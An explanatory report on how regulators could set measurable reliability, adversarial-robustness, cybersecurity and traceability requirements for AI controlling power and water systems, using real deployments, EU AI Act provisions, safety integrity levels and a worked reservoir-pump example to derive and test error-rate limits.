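# Numeric requirements for AI in critical infrastructure: reliability, adversarial robustness, cybersecurity and traceability

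## AI in the control of power, water and other essential services

Critical infrastructure means services whose failure endangers many people, such as electricity, water, transport and telecommunications. Computers have run much of the equipment behind these services for decades, mostly by following fixed rules that an engineer wrote and can check line by line, such as starting a pump when a tank is low. Some operators now use artificial intelligence for part of this work, which here mostly means software that learns its behaviour from data.

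A learned model can use more measurements than a rule or a busy operator can, but it is harder to check because engineers cannot read it as they would a rule. A model that worked well last year may also fail once conditions drift from its training data. A national regulator that wants to allow such systems therefore needs measurable requirements, such as how often a system may issue a dangerous command, how long it may be out of service, how much tampering it must withstand and what records it must keep.

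Much of the AI that utilities use does not control equipment. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as typical uses. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) adds demand forecasting and deciding which maintenance to do first. How much harm an error can do depends largely on where in the utility's network the AI is used. A wrong pump command can empty a reservoir, which is much more serious than a customer being annoyed by a chatbot's wrong answer.

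### Operational technology and its layers

Operational technology consists of the computers and devices that measure and control physical equipment, such as the controller that opens a valve in a waterworks and the screen on which an operator watches the water level. The office computers that send out the bills are information technology (IT). Faults in IT can lose data or money, and faults in operational technology can also injure people. Engineers in the field therefore use "safety" to mean protection against physical harm and "security" to mean protection of information and systems against intruders.

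Engineers commonly describe an industrial control network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from machinery at the bottom to head office systems at the top. The table below condenses the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight US and foreign partner agencies.

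| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and pump drives | None of its own; the devices supply data for training models |
| 1: Local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (small, rugged industrial computers) and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
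| 2: Local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens for one process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the "historian", a database of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents that improve business processes; analysis of plant data together with office data |

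Information moves up through these levels, and commands move down. In a waterworks, a sensor at level 0 measures the height of water in a tank. A controller at level 1 reads the sensor and runs the pump. At level 2, a supervisory system, usually called SCADA, gathers readings from many controllers, shows them to the operator and sends the operator's instructions back to the controllers. The historian at level 3 stores the readings, and the business levels may receive a copy.

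According to CISA, levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models, which are comparatively narrow programs that turn measurements into a number or a category, such as the expected demand for water or the likelihood that a bearing is failing. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported. An AI agent is software that carries out a series of actions on its own, often using a language model.

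The split has technical reasons. Control equipment has to respond within strict time limits, which a large model may miss. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. These models also sometimes state plausible falsehoods. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

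Almost all the examples in the table detect, predict or recommend. Only the level 1 entry comes close to control, but several utilities have already given AI a larger role in control than that.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

An AI that advises gives an operator a forecast, warning or plan, and the operator decides whether to use it. An AI that acts sends its output directly to the equipment, or to the market that determines how the equipment runs, without human approval. CISA makes much the same distinction between "passive" and "active" systems, and urges caution with active ones because a problem can escalate before any operator notices it.

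GridOptions is a clear example of AI that advises operators. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses it to manage congestion, which occurs when the lines cannot carry all the power that producers and consumers want to move. One remedy is to reconfigure the connections inside substations so that the power takes other paths. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers the control room a set of alternative plans (*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, 2025), so the AI's role is to decide which plans the operator sees. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of the field, calls it the first decision-support tool of its type in real control rooms. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis written at TenneT, places it in "assistance mode", in which recommendations go only from the tool to the operator.

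The California Independent System Operator, which manages most of the state's grid, uses a language-model system in a similar role. Owners of power lines and generators must ask before taking equipment out of service, and an incomplete or inaccurate request can cause trouble in real-time operation. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) introduced the system as a pilot that would look for anomalies in these requests and suggest next steps, leaving the final decision to the operators. The vendor has since reported that the system is in daily use. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro) reports that it reviews more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers still make the final decision. The AI's errors can still matter, because a reviewer who has come to rely on its flags may approve a faulty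 request that it missed.

In Switzerland, a tool of this kind moved from recommending actions to carrying them out. Generation and consumption on a power grid must match at every moment to keep the frequency at 50 hertz. When they don't, the grid company Swissgrid buys "control energy", reserve power that it can call up at short notice. Of the two main products available, it prefers to use a manually activated reserve first and save an automatic one for critical situations. The choice must be made early, and Swissgrid acknowledges in its project description, *Optimizer Autopilot*, that staff in a busy control room hardly have time for the analysis.

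The Optimizer began as a decision-support tool that the control room barely used. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, recalls that the operators were sceptical and that Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the company put a fully automatic version into operation. The AI now forecasts the coming imbalance, decides how much control energy the grid needs and from which market, and activates it. Operators keep an overview and check the results regularly. A system approved to advise operators can be given automatic control within months, with much of the same software, so a regulator's approval has to state which of these uses it covers.

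The most extensive example in water supply comes from South Korea, where the state water company K-water has run its Hwaseong treatment plant with AI since 2022. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, sensors measure the quantity and quality of the water, the SCADA system collects the readings, the AI calculates the best settings, and the equipment applies them, including by switching pumps on and off. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, reports that the AI analyses the data every one to five minutes and then sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules.

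Operators used to choose the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle out, from laboratory tests and experience. This took more than half an hour when the incoming water changed suddenly. The AI now sorts the raw water into one of ten types by its temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity. A model then predicts the right dose, and the plant adds it automatically. The plant uses small predictive models, such as random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. It also runs an energy system that forecasts demand and works out which combination of pumps will meet it with the least electricity. K-water says this system "suggests" plans, so the plant uses AI both to give advice and to act automatically.

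Shin counts 43 plants nationwide in the programme and puts the savings at about $6.8 million a year. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports that the plant cut power consumption by 10% and chemical use by 14%. Neither source reports how often the AI chooses a wrong dose or pump setting. Savings are easy to read off an electricity bill, but an error rate requires someone to define an error and count how often it occurs, and a utility has little reason to publish that rate until a regulator asks for it.

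### Reliability, adversarial robustness, cybersecurity and traceability

A regulator could ask for four properties in such a system, and each needs its own kind of test.

**Reliability** is the degree to which the system does its job correctly and on time under the conditions it was built for. It needs separate numbers for the frequency of unsafe commands, meaning outputs that would cause harm if nothing downstream stopped them, and for uptime, the share of time the function works as specified.

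**Adversarial robustness** is the degree to which a system's outputs stay safe when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. Random sensor noise rarely produces the inputs a model handles worst, but an attacker searches for them, and for some models a very small change to the input is enough to cause a failure.

**Cybersecurity** means protecting the system and its data from unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. It covers the computer that runs the model, the network around it, and the files that hold the model and its training data.

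**Traceability** is the ability to reconstruct a system's inputs and outputs and which version of the model was running. An expert quoted by Wilden doubts that most utilities today could reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

A system can have any one of reliability, adversarial robustness, cybersecurity and traceability without the others. A controller that errs once in ten years may fail the first time someone falsifies a reading. A model that withstands every falsified reading may run on a computer with a default password, and a secure computer may host a model that errs every week. A flawless log may not prevent any of the failures it records.

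*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) is a two-page concept note on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's plans for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. It mentions reliability expectations, a "heightened need for adversarial robustness", autonomous response to cyber incidents, and recommendations with rationales that an auditor can trace. It gives no numbers for any of them.

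### The pump example

The pump example is invented to make the numbers easier to follow, and its figures do not come from any real plant. It resembles one part of what K-water's AI does, but is simplified to keep the arithmetic short.

A town draws its drinking water from a reservoir, and pumps refill it. Every five minutes an AI reads the water level and other measurements and sets the speed of the pumps. That makes 12 decisions an hour and 288 a day, or

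12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year.

In the Purdue model, the sensors and pumps are at level 0 and the controllers that drive the pumps are at level 1. The AI is at level 2 and sends commands to the controllers. No person approves these commands, so this is an AI that acts. A command is unsafe if it sets a pump speed so low that the town would drain the reservoir if the speed were maintained.

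Two safeguards can stop such a command from emptying the reservoir. The first is a bounds checker, a simple conventional program that rejects any command outside fixed limits. It stops nine in ten unsafe commands. It misses the rest because it checks only whether a command is within those limits, and a low speed that is acceptable at 3 a.m. can be dangerous at 7 a.m., when the town is getting up.

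The second safeguard is a low-level switch in the reservoir. If the water falls to a set mark, the switch makes the pumps run, regardless of what the AI has commanded. The switch is independent: it shares no sensors or software with the AI or the bounds checker. It fails once in every 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the water has actually fallen to the mark.

The plant also has a fallback controller, the conventional control that takes over when the operator or an automatic rule disengages the AI. In this plant, it is a level controller that increases pumping as the water level falls and reduces it as the level rises. It keeps the reservoir filled but uses more electricity than the AI because it doesn't account for tariffs or the next day's demand.

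The plant needs this controller because, unlike many machines, it cannot be made safe by cutting the power when operators doubt the computer. A factory press that stops moving can no longer crush a hand, but if the pumps stop, the town keeps using water for drinking, washing and fighting fires until the reservoir runs dry. Any rule for switching off the plant's AI must therefore also specify what will keep the pumps running.

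## What regulators require today, and the forms a numeric rule can take

Today's rules give an operator little guidance on how often the pump AI may err. Most name the properties that AI in critical infrastructure should have but leave the figures to the operator, a standards committee or a later document. The European Union has the most detailed law, but it is doubtful whether that law covers the pump AI.

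### High-risk infrastructure systems under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists uses that put a system in this class. For infrastructure, the list covers AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

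For infrastructure, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) emphasise an AI system's purpose. A system counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure by detecting dangerous situations, detecting maintenance needs that would become dangerous if ignored, preventing harm, limiting harm, reducing its consequences, or supervising another system that performs a safety function. AI that only informs, organises or optimises is excluded. By contrast, a test based on the effects of failure would easily cover the pump AI, since a run of low pump speeds could empty the reservoir.

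The Commission's examples show how narrow this is. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, and so is a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic. AI cameras that guard the perimeter of an electricity site are also high-risk, because they protect the site physically. But a system that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk, and neither is an AI that forecasts grid imbalances under a worker's supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in the imbalance forecaster could mislead market players, affect grid stability and lead to faults in the electricity supply, but it sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm.

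On this reading the pump AI would probably fall outside the law. It makes pumping cheaper than a conventional controller does, which is optimisation. It could cause a loss of water supply, but the draft's passage on traffic systems treats an effect on a service's availability as less than harm to the infrastructure itself. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and this plant has a low-level switch. A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the Commission's example of limiting harm is an AI that controls and adjusts a function of the infrastructure. The Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, would support that argument. They justify the category by the danger that a failure poses to life and health on a large scale, and the loss of a town's water supply fits that description better than the failure of a camera on a fence.

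Coverage also depends on the operator, because the European Commission reads the Act as covering only those that a member state has designated as "critical entities" under a separate directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's briefing, notes that the same AI falls outside the category if its operator lacks that status. A small town's water company, for example, may well not have been designated.

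The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy.

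### Article 15 and the unfinished standards

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. According to the summary on the European Commission's page *Article 15*, the provider, usually the developer, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The system should also resist errors and faults, and the provider must guard against attacks such as tampering with training data.

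Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. Suppose the provider of the pump AI declares that 99.9% of its commands are safe. With 105,120 decisions a year, the other 0.1% comes to about 105 unsafe commands, or two a week. The provider has met the duty to declare a figure, but neither it nor the water company can tell from the Act whether that figure is acceptable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

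The EU usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, technical documents that its standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

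CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can now skip the formal vote if a draft does well in its public enquiry, and deal with the comments in the next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. As a result, a first edition may be published with known objections unanswered.

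The drafts on logging (prEN 18229-1) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) are still in development, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. It is less clear which standard will cover accuracy and robustness. The Luxembourg list gives the second part of the 18229 series the title "Transparency", but the entry from the German standards body DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency. In August 2026 the framework gained a new project, a fourth part called "Accuracy". The committee seems to be splitting up the subjects, which would put the accuracy standard well behind the others.

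Even the finished standards may contain few numeric limits. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It recommends that standards instead govern how providers choose their thresholds and require providers to show that the choice is appropriate.

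The missing standards are one reason EU lawmakers postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems already in use by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company that starts using an AI system before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore run it for its whole life without meeting Article 15.

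### Guidance and law outside the EU

The United States has no comparable federal law, and its guidance for infrastructure operators is voluntary. The guidance from CISA and its partners sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance for it, and build in oversight and failsafes. A table in the guidance lists risks such as model drift and false alarms, with the likely effect of each on the plant and the relevant advice. It gives no numeric limit for drift or false alarms.

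NIST's planned profile might become more specific. In their concept note, Sheh and Stanley promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps". Their examples include systems with verifiable performance guarantees and monitors that detect when conditions are outside the range in which engineers verified the model. Each of these could be given a numeric requirement. NIST does not appear to have published a draft since releasing the note in April 2026. On the project's web page, NIST provides the note for download and invites experts to join a discussion group.

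Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, requires anyone who deploys AI that controls a critical infrastructure facility, even in part, to write a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework such as NIST's. The Act sets no limit on the risk the policy may accept. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies AI in energy supply and drinking-water production as "high-impact" and requires risk management, human supervision and documentation, but it also sets no error limit. Japan's guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety, first issued in 2020 for oil and chemical plants, sort AI functions into levels by how serious an error would be and how well people could avert the harm. They call for stronger evidence at the higher levels.

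Russia considered a much cruder rule in a bill described by Soloviova (2026) in *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*. Critical information infrastructure could have used only models from a government register of "trusted" AI, and operators would have had to keep an incident log and immediately disconnect any system that threatened to cause harm. An inspector can clearly tell whether a model is registered, but registration doesn't account for the plant where the model is used. The danger depends just as much on the plant, so a model that controls pumps could be harmless at one reservoir and dangerous at another.

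On 8 July 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a shorter law without the register or the concept of trusted models, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A presidential council had criticised the earlier text, but the objections Denuo reports concerned the Civil Code and copyright, so the register's removal is poor evidence on whether one could work.

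The Russian law does include a numeric threshold. It applies only to general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. The small predictive models that typically work close to equipment, including any likely version of the pump AI, fall below that threshold. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) explains that the government may still require Russian-developed models in cases it chooses. Those models must pass a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", but the check doesn't measure how often they would leave a reservoir short of water.

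Agarwal and Nene (2025) reviewed India's digital regulations in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* and found that existing law covers attacks on telecommunications networks and data leaks but largely misses AI that performs badly. A model whose accuracy slowly declines may degrade service for months without any intruder or breach to report. They also find the EU's reporting duty too narrow, because for infrastructure it applies only to a "serious and irreversible disruption". A town's water outage that is repaired after two days might not qualify.

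Telecommunications at least has an agreed set of measurements. In January 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, approved a recommendation with methods and metrics for tracking drift, prediction accuracy and input data quality in AI that helps run networks, according to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*. The recommendation is not mandatory, but it gives regulators defined quantities they could set limits on, which Article 15 does not.

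### Three forms a rule can take

A regulator that wants to go further can set a number itself, approve a number that the operator derives, or require the operator to follow a process. The table shows how each rule might be worded for the pump example, with N as a placeholder for the applicable figure.

| Form of rule | Possible wording | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator fixes the number | An AI that controls reservoir pumps may issue at most N unsafe commands a year | The operator's count against N |
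| The operator derives the number and the regulator approves it | The operator must calculate how many unsafe commands its plant can tolerate and stay within the approved figure | The calculation, then the count |
| The operator follows a process | The operator must test the AI before every update and investigate every unsafe command | The records of tests and investigations |

**A number set by the regulator** is the easiest to enforce. Every plant faces the same limit, laboratories know what to test for, and operators cannot negotiate it down. The public can also compare one utility with another.

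The main objection is that a single figure cannot suit every system. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues this about robustness. A common definition calls a model robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. To test a model against that definition, someone must first decide which changes count as small, which outputs matter and how steady they must be. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For instance, protection against deliberate attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may hardly matter for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. The paper concludes that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, so a system can be robust in one setting and fragile in another.

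The pump example supports them. A rule might allow a 1% error in any sensor to change the AI's output by at most 5%. If such an error makes the pumps run 10% faster, the plant breaks the rule and wastes some electricity. But if the pumps are barely meeting the town's demand and the error slows them by 4%, the reservoir starts to drain even though the plant complies. A general limit on output changes would therefore be precise but still allow dangerous ones.

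This is a strong argument against one robustness figure for all AI, but it does not rule out figures for a particular job. For example, a rule could require "no unsafe pump command when an attacker can shift the level reading by up to 10 centimetres", which specifies both what must stay stable and what it must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms and principles, and separate standards for each domain to identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. They also want a regularly updated collection of methods and benchmarks, because a fixed standard can go out of date as the technology changes.

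Even within one domain, plants differ in how long their operators have to notice and correct a fault. A reservoir that holds three days' water gives enough time, but one that holds six hours' may not. A limit strict enough for the smaller reservoir would impose needless costs on the larger one.

**A number the operator derives** can reflect such differences. The operator starts from the harm the regulator will tolerate, works back through the plant's safeguards, and proposes a limit for the AI. The JRC recommends something close to this for European standards.

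The weakness is that the operator also chooses the assumptions. The pump plant's bounds checker misses one in ten unsafe commands. If the operator claimed that it misses only one in 100, the same calculation would permit ten times as many unsafe commands. A regulator needs engineers who can catch such a claim, and test data to check it against. Small utilities may struggle to produce the calculation, so a regulator could publish a cautious default figure that any plant may adopt instead.

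**A duty to follow a process** depends least on measurement, so it can apply before anyone has agreed on a metric. It can also address causes of failure, such as careless updates, that may not show up in an error count until something goes wrong. The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, takes this form. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the quality management system it specifies, which covers governance, documentation and control over how a provider develops and maintains its AI.

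A provider can follow every procedure and still deliver a bad model. An auditor can confirm from the records that the provider ran a test, but has no grounds to object to a poor result if the rule sets no limit. In its brief, the JRC asks for standards that cover the product as well as the organisation behind it, because existing international standards often concentrate on the organisation.

These forms work better together than alone. The regulator can set numeric limits on outcomes, such as how often a reservoir may run dry, because the people who drink the water have the same interest in it whatever software runs the pumps. How many AI errors are compatible with that outcome depends on the plant, so a derived limit makes sense for those errors. Process duties can then cover what nobody yet knows how to measure well. The regulator still needs enough staff to check the derivations, which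 is a reason to keep the list of covered systems short.

### Which AI functions to cover

That list depends mainly on how much harm an error could do and whether the AI can act without a person's approval. Model size matters much less, because a pump model with a few thousand parameters can do more harm than a billing chatbot with a hundred billion.

Under the EU's draft guidelines, assessors could count backups when they decide whether a system is high-risk, and so exempt the pump AI because of its low-level switch. Nobody would then have a duty under the Act to show that the switch works, although its failure rate of once in 100 demands holds only as long as someone maintains and tests it. It would be safer to decide coverage by what would happen if nothing stopped the error, and to count the switch later, when setting the limit on unsafe commands. This would cover more systems than the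 Commission's approach, and some of those would need only a loose limit. The regulator could keep the number manageable with a threshold for harm, for example by covering only functions whose failure could leave 10,000 people without water for a day. A harm threshold would also cover dangerous systems at companies that no government has designated as critical.

An AI's authority to act is hard to judge because staff who rely on the AI may approve its mistakes. CISA warns that they may also lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that in the EU, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission's examples are less consistent. It treats AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns as high-risk, but not AI that warns the same kind of control room of a coming outage, because it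 considers the warning only one precaution among several.

A regulator could measure human control directly by having the operator insert faulty recommendations during drills and counting how many the staff reject. If they reject 19 in 20, the system really is advisory, but if they accept half, the regulator should treat it as an AI that acts. The drills should give staff no more time than a busy shift does, which at Swissgrid was very little.

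An AI's authority can also change after it is approved. The Act covers older systems only if their design changes significantly, so an EU utility that made the same move as Swissgrid might argue that it had only removed an approval step and was still exempt. A national rule can close that loophole by requiring a new approval whenever an AI gains the power to act.

Under this approach, the pump AI and K-water's automatic chemical dosing would both need the full set of numeric limits, because they act on a town's drinking water without human approval. GridOptions, which proposes grid plans to Dutch operators, could also contribute to serious harm, but its limits would cover how often it proposes a dangerous plan and how often the operators fail to reject one. A billing chatbot would need none of these limits unless it had access to the pumps.

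## Setting an error-rate limit and showing that it is met

An error-rate limit is the highest permitted frequency of unsafe commands, per year or per decision. A regulator can derive it from the harm it will tolerate. In the pump example, we assume that the regulator accepts one loss of the town's water supply in 1,000 years from AI errors.

Even with this limit, which sounds very strict for one town, a country with 500 such plants would have an outage about every two years, in addition to those caused by burst mains and power cuts. Engineers cannot calculate whether one in 1,000 years is the right figure, and standards bodies tend to leave the choice to others. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard in support of the EU's AI Act, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level.

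### From a tolerable harm to a limit

The calculation works backwards from the empty reservoir. The low-level switch fails once in 100 demands, so the water may fall to the switch's mark once in ten years:

0.001 losses a year ÷ 0.01 = 0.1 demands a year.

The bounds checker stops nine in ten unsafe commands, so it takes ten of them to cause one demand on the switch. The AI may therefore issue

0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 unsafe command a year.

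This assumes that every unsafe command that gets past the checker drains the reservoir down to the mark. The AI may correct itself five minutes later, so the limit is conservative.

Safety engineers usually run this calculation in the other direction. They know how often a protective device will have to act, and they divide the tolerable accident frequency by that demand rate to find how reliable the device must be. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a guide from the control-equipment maker Omron, explains this method. In this case the plant already has its switch, so the unknown is how many demands the AI may cause.

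One unsafe command in 105,120 decisions is about 9.5 in a million. An AI whose commands are safe 99.9% of the time, as in the earlier Article 15 example, would have an error rate about 105 times this limit. The yearly limit should be the binding one, because a per-decision limit allows more unsafe commands a year when the AI decides more often. If the operator had the AI set the pumps every minute, a limit of 9.5 in a million would allow five unsafe commands a year.

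### Safety integrity levels

Engineers already have a scale for figures like these in IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. Each level has one range of figures for equipment that acts only rarely, such as the low-level switch, and another for functions in frequent or constant use.

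| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | The hourly range in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | One failure in 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | One in 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | One in 1,100 to 11,000 years |
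| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | One in 11,000 to 110,000 years |

The switch fails once in 100 demands, which puts it at the better end of SIL 1. The bounds checker misses one unsafe command in ten and just fails to qualify for SIL 1. The AI runs constantly, so the hourly column applies to it. Its limit of one unsafe command a year is more than ten times the highest rate SIL 1 allows. If the plant had neither safeguard, the AI alone would have to meet the limit of one in 1,000 years, which is in the SIL 2 range.

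These comparisons concern frequency only. Engineers assign a level to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve, and a developer must also follow prescribed methods of design and testing to achieve it. Developers need these methods because software faults, unlike the random wear of a relay, are "systematic", meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until someone corrects the design. IEC 61508 deals with such faults mainly through rules on how engineers specify, write and check a program. Those rules fit a learned model badly because nobody wrote a full specification of it.

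The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For class III, there are no known methods yet that would reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models usually belong in class II or III.

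TR 5469 also grades how a plant uses the AI, from level A, where the AI is part of a safety-related system, to level D, where it cannot affect the safety function. The pump AI fits level C, which covers AI that is outside the safety function but can still influence it. TR 5469 gives the example of an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the pump AI changes how often the switch has to act. Without the switch and the checker, the AI itself would have to protect the supply, and it would move to level A1, which covers AI that makes automatic decisions within a safety-related system.

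The report gives no failure rate for any of these combinations. It recommends basing test size on the target failure rate and the desired confidence. It also recommends designing the system to tolerate an AI failure over relying only on improving the AI. The pump calculation supports this because adding an ordinary switch makes the AI's error-rate limit a hundred times higher.

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a series of technical specifications, numbered 22440. According to DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI, and for AI as a design tool. BSI, the British standards body, lists the effect of security threats on safety among the topics. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give application examples, and the comment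 period on its committee draft closed in April 2026. Developers are meant to use part 1 together with existing functional safety standards, so their numeric limits will probably still come from the SIL ranges.

### The zero-failure rule

An operator who accepts the limit of one unsafe command a year still has to show that the AI meets it. The simplest evidence is a long run without an unsafe command.

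Suppose the AI has a probability p of issuing an unsafe command at each decision, and that the decisions are independent. The probability of n safe decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a run so long that an AI exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. An error-free run of this length supports the limit with 95% confidence, meaning that an AI whose error rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the AI has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

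IEC 61508 has long contained this rule. An annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), a reprint of part 7 of the 2000 edition, applies it to existing software with a record of use. At 95% confidence, software that acts on demand needs 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 300,000 for SIL 4. Software in constant use needs 3 million failure-free hours (about 340 years) for SIL 1 and 3 billion for SIL 4. These figures are for the stricter end of each SIL's range.

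When p is 9.5 in a million, the pump AI must make about 315,000 safe decisions in a row, which takes three years of operation. The table shows how much the safeguards contribute.

| Safeguards in the plant | Limit for the AI | Comparable level | Failure-free evidence at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One unsafe command in 1,000 years | SIL 2 | 3,000 years |
| Switch only | One in 10 years | Just short of SIL 1 | 30 years |
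| Switch and bounds checker | One a year | Far short of SIL 1 | 3 years |

During those three years, the AI can run in parallel with the conventional controller, with its commands recorded but not carried out, so the test doesn't put the town's water at risk. A simulator would be much faster. At ten decisions a second, it would complete 315,000 in under nine hours. Whether simulated decisions are as good evidence as real ones depends on the assumptions discussed below.

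A zero-failure test often rejects good systems. An AI that issues one unsafe command every ten years on average is ten times better than the limit, but it has a 26% chance of failing the three-year run. The tester can reduce that risk by allowing one unsafe command. The run must then last 4.7 years, or about 499,000 decisions, to give the same 95% confidence, and the good AI's chance of failing drops to 8%. Allowing two unsafe commands would require a run of 6.3 years.

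The tester has to choose the pass rule before the run starts. Suppose the plan requires three years without an unsafe command, the AI issues one, and the tester then extends the run to 4.7 years under the rule that allows one. An AI whose error rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to almost 8%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

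### Why testing cannot show very low rates

A common target in aviation is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 34 years, and any correction to the software would restart the count.

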